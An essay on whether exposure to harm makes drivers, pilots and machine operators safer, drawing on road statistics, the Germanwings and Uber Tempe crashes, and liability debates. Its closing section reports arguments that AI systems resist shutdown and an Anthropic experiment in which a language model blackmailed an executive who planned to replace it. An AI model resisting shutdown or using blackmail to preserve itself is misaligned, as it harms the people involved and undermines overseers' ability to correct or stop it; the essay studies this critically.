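Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, uses "skin in the game" to mean exposure to the harm that one's own decisions may cause. Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that anyone whose actions could harm others should bear some of the damage. They model this rule on a law of Hammurabi, king of Babylon about 3,800 years ago, which prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows more about the foundations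 than any inspector and can hide poor work there.

Taleb and Sandis expect having something to lose to make people safer in two ways. It deters those who would knowingly pass a risk on to others, and it gradually removes those who misjudge risks. In *Skin in the Game*, a talk at Google, Taleb (2019) applied the second point to pilots, because incompetent ones die along with their passengers. He also said that we seldom hear of people who drive at 150 miles an hour against the traffic because they are already dead.

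The Babylonian law gives the builder a stake in whether the house stands. Taleb's rule therefore requires that whoever makes or runs a machine has something to lose, even if the machine itself does not. Taleb and Sandis call the rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they acknowledge that overconfident chief executives may take more risk when they have invested in their own companies. Where nobody can enforce the rule, they recommend reducing the consequences of errors, as guards and speed limits do for robots.

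### Drivers who risk their own lives

Driving is a good test of whether having something to lose keeps people attentive and restrained, because drivers can be hurt in their own crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation counts 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024. The alcohol figures come from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026), the speeding figures from Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026), and the distraction figures from Land Line's *Safer roads?* (2026).

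| Factor in the crash | Deaths in 2024 | Share of road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-impaired driver | 11,904 | 30% |
| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% |
| Distracted driver | 3,208 | 8% |

The rows include passengers and pedestrians, and they overlap, since a drunk driver may also be speeding. The figure for distraction is probably too low, because a glance at a phone leaves little evidence unless the driver admits to it.

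Nearly all of these drivers had a lot to lose and could have reduced the risk by taking a taxi, slowing down or putting the phone away. Alcohol also weakens the judgement that would make a person stop, so having something to lose does less to restrain drivers when they are drunk, which is when they most need restraint.

NHTSA's *Speeding* reports that half the speeding drivers of passenger vehicles in fatal crashes in 2024 wore no seat belt, compared with 21 per cent of the other drivers. The true gap may be smaller, because a speeding driver who crashes alone is counted only if the crash kills them, and people without belts die more often. Still, the drivers who take the greatest risks have the most reason to wear a belt, and the fact that so many did not suggests that fear of death does not govern how they drive.

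Risking their own lives does so little to make drivers careful partly because death on any one trip is very unlikely. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance that somebody dies on a ten-mile trip is about one in 8.4 million. If using a phone tripled the danger, the chance would still be only one in 2.8 million. A driver can therefore check a phone a thousand times without a crash and come to believe that it is safe.

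The prospect of a fine may restrain drivers more than the risk of death, because they think a fine is more likely. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* records that deaths fell from the year before by 5.2 per cent in speeding-related crashes, 3.9 per cent in alcohol-related ones and 2.3 per cent in those involving distraction. Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists* (2026) gives an early estimate of a further 11 per cent fall in speeding deaths in 2025. Drivers presumably valued their lives just as much throughout, so the improvement must have other causes. According to Land Line, NHTSA credits its work with the police, among other things, and if it is right, the threat of fines probably helped.

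These figures leave out the drivers whom the stake did restrain, such as someone who takes a taxi home for fear of crashing. Measuring the effect requires a change in what drivers have to lose. Seat belts provide one, because a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by nearly half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with better protection would take more risks and endanger pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this idea on American seat belt laws in 2003 and found that the laws saved lives inside cars, with no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to people outside. Reducing the stake by that much apparently made little difference to how people drove, although removing it completely might have a larger effect.

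A machine with nothing to lose can compensate for some of drivers' inattention. Potter reports NHTSA's estimate that automatic emergency braking would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once new cars and vans must have it. The agency has just delayed the deadline by two years.

Having something to lose can also make people less safe, as fear may have done among air-defence crews who believed they were under attack. Petrov's reasons for restraint were mostly technical.

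### Learning from harm

Taleb's claim that bad drivers remove themselves from the road is true of the man driving at 150 miles an hour against the traffic. For ordinary recklessness it works very slowly. Suppose a driver has ten times the national death rate and covers 12,000 miles a year. The chance of a death is then

10 × 1.19 / 100,000,000 × 12,000 = 0.0014 a year,

or about one in 700. Even if the driver was always the one to die, about 93 per cent of such drivers would survive 50 years on the road. Courts and insurers can remove them much sooner.

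People also cannot learn from a crash that kills them. When Taleb's incompetent pilot dies, others can learn from the crash only if investigators find out what went wrong. Airliners became safer partly because other crews and engineers read the accident reports. Learning this way does not require having suffered, so it works for machines too, as when one correction updates a whole fleet of driverless taxis.

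Regulators can also remove dangerous machines, as Taleb's filter removes dangerous drivers. California suspended all of Cruise's driverless taxis in the state. But a fleet keeps running until somebody decides to stop it, and the 737 MAX kept flying between its two crashes.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

Having their own life at stake does not restrain people who no longer want to live. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concluded in 2016 that Lubitz had crashed it deliberately.

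Lubitz had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and saw several doctors in the months before the crash. One referred him to a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash. None of them told the aviation authorities, and the BEA found that German rules did not make clear when a danger to the public overrides a patient's confidentiality.

The system relied on pilots to report when they were unfit to fly. The BEA thought Lubitz had probably kept quiet because he feared losing his right to work as a pilot, and noted that he had no insurance to replace the lost income. He no longer valued his life enough for it to restrain him, but he still had a livelihood to lose, which gave him a reason to hide his illness.

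Such crashes are very rare. Airlines made more than 300 million flights in the 2010s, and apart from Germanwings, investigators attributed only one fatal airliner crash in that decade to a pilot's deliberate act, the loss of a Mozambican jet with 33 people on board in 2013. A few other crashes remain unexplained. Germanwings is therefore weak evidence that human pilots are often dangerous, but the crash killed everyone on board, and nobody could step in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

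The aircraft's computers did not prevent the crash. The autopilot accepted an altitude far below the mountains ahead, and the ground warning system could sound an alarm but not take control.

### The test car in Tempe

The person supervising a self-driving test car has something to lose, even if the software does not. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in November 2019.

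The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 360 feet away, travelling at 44 miles an hour, and could have stopped in about 80 feet under hard braking. But its software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

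The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to stop the two systems interfering with each other. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It added that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had recently cut the staff in each car from two to one. It recorded videos of its operators but rarely watched them.

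A collision with a pedestrian put the operator in little physical danger, so she had less to lose than a driver heading for a wall. But she still risked her job, her liberty and a guilty conscience. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' probation. She took her eyes off the road despite these risks, as Bainbridge's account of people who monitor reliable machines would lead us to expect.

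It is also hard to see how having something to lose would have helped the software. It discarded a pedestrian's past path whenever it relabelled her, so it could not predict where she was going. Only Uber's engineers and managers could have changed that, and their incentives mattered most.

### Who answers for a machine

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does.

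1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it.
2. When a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can fully do so.
3. Some of the harm it does is therefore nobody's responsibility.

He thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and accepting that gap.

The Tempe case does not fit the argument well, because the NTSB traced the death to decisions that identifiable people could have made differently. OpenAI's agents fit better, since nobody chose their behaviour, though staff had seen warnings and let the tests continue. The first premise is also open to doubt. In many places, the keeper of a dangerous animal must by law pay for the injuries it causes, whether or not the keeper could have foreseen them, and lawmakers could treat learning machines the same way. Such a rule would compensate the victims,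 but Matthias could still say that it makes somebody pay without showing that anybody was to blame.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for each death. In his view, neither the programmer nor the commander can be, because the weapon makes choices that they did not determine. The weapon can't be held responsible either, because that would require being able to punish it, and a machine cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

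Critics reply that a commander who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow's conclusion also does not depend on how often the weapon makes mistakes, since it would apply equally to one that killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do. It is therefore an argument about justice in war and does not show whether machines or people are more dangerous.

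In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem, that people may be blamed for accidents over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its makers. Her main cases were the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

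In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and a grand jury indicted the operator the following year. She had certainly neglected her job, so she deserved some of the blame. But she had no say in the one-second delay or the cut in staff, and the people who made those decisions faced no charges.

### Whether penalties reach the people who design machines

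Supporters of step 4 may accept all this and say that somebody with a stake always stands behind a machine.

Nicolas Economou, the head of a legal software company, says that people can be held accountable in ways that machines cannot. He expects makers to bear more of the liability as drivers have less control over their cars.

Companies do suffer when their machines cause harm. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, suspended its tests for months and sold its self-driving business in 2020. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA over the MAX.

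A loss to the company may still miss the people who made the decision. Taleb and Sandis use a simple model to explain why. A manager receives a share γ of the gains in every good period and pays nothing in a bad one, but the first bad period ends the arrangement. If each period is good with probability F, and the average gain in a good period is G, the manager can expect to earn

γ · G · F / (1 − F).

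The size of the loss does not appear in the formula. The manager can expect nine paid periods if F is 0.9 and ninety-nine if F is 0.99. A manager who can swap frequent small losses for a rare disaster can therefore expect to earn eleven times as much for the same average gain, however many people the disaster hurts.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019. He received no severance pay but left with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Prosecutors charged only one person over the MAX, Mark Forkner, a senior Boeing pilot whom they accused of misleading the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Nobody faced charges for letting MCAS depend on one sensor. Cruise's federal penalties were also for incomplete or false reports about the crash, not for the software that moved the taxi.

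Civil courts sometimes hold the company that designed the machine partly responsible. In August 2025, a Florida jury put a third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash on Tesla, whose Autopilot was steering while the driver reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal.

Liability could also fall on people who refuse to use machines. Economou cites the T. J. Hooper case of the 1930s, in which a company lost two barges in a storm partly because it had not fitted its boats with radios. The court held that a company must adopt a precaution that plainly works. Economou asks whether a driver might one day be more liable for choosing to drive when a safer automated car was available.

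Harsher penalties for individuals would not necessarily make machines safer. An engineer who fears prosecution has a reason to conceal a fault, much as Lubitz concealed his illness. To reduce this fear among pilots, the US Federal Aviation Administration has, since the 1970s, generally waived fines and suspensions for those who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. Others can then learn about errors that pilots would have hidden for fear of punishment.

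### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers want to give machines something to lose. Epoché Magazine (2023) suggests that, given enough time, people might make computers care by making them heed limits such as time and finitude. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, made a more concrete proposal in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019).

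Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits it needs to survive. Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, which could detect damage and strain all over the body. The robot's basic task would be to keep itself within its limits. It would sense how well it was doing through something like feelings, and it would judge its actions partly by their effect on its survival.

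The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of such a robot. Simple machines already regulate themselves, as when a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger or a phone shuts down because it is too hot, but few people would say that these machines care. Haugeland's difficulty applies here too, because a robot's behaviour would not show whether it really cared, although for safety the behaviour matters more.

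A robot that protects itself may protect others as well. One that learns to avoid falling over, for instance, is less likely to land on someone. The interests conflict when saving a person would damage the robot. Suppose a delivery robot can carry on, with probability q of hitting a child and doing harm H, or drive into a wall and do damage S to itself. If it multiplies its own damage by a weight w, it chooses the wall only when

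q · H > w · S, which means q > w · S / H.

Suppose H is a thousand times S. With w at 1, the robot drives into the wall if the chance of hitting the child is above one in a thousand. Raising w to 100 raises that threshold to one in ten, so a robot with more to lose accepts more danger to the child.

Isaac Asimov anticipated the problem in his fictional laws of robotics, from 1942, which let a robot protect itself only when this does not conflict with protecting or obeying people. Man and Damasio suggested two provisional rules for their robots, to feel good and to feel empathy, so that another's pain would count as a loss to the robot too. This would help if engineers knew how to build empathy and could make it strong enough, but even in people, empathy does not always outweigh the desire to feel good.

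Switching a machine off raises the same conflict. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. Man and Damasio's design would make survival itself the goal.

Anthropic tested something similar in 2025 by placing language models in a fictional company, where they read emails saying that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and nobody knows whether a model has anything to lose in Haugeland's sense. The result still suggests that a threat to a machine's continued operation can make it behave worse towards people.

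A robot that counts being switched off as an injury would have a reason to keep people away from its emergency stop. Designers could exclude shutdown from what it counts as injury, but the robot would then have nothing to lose when people most need to control it.
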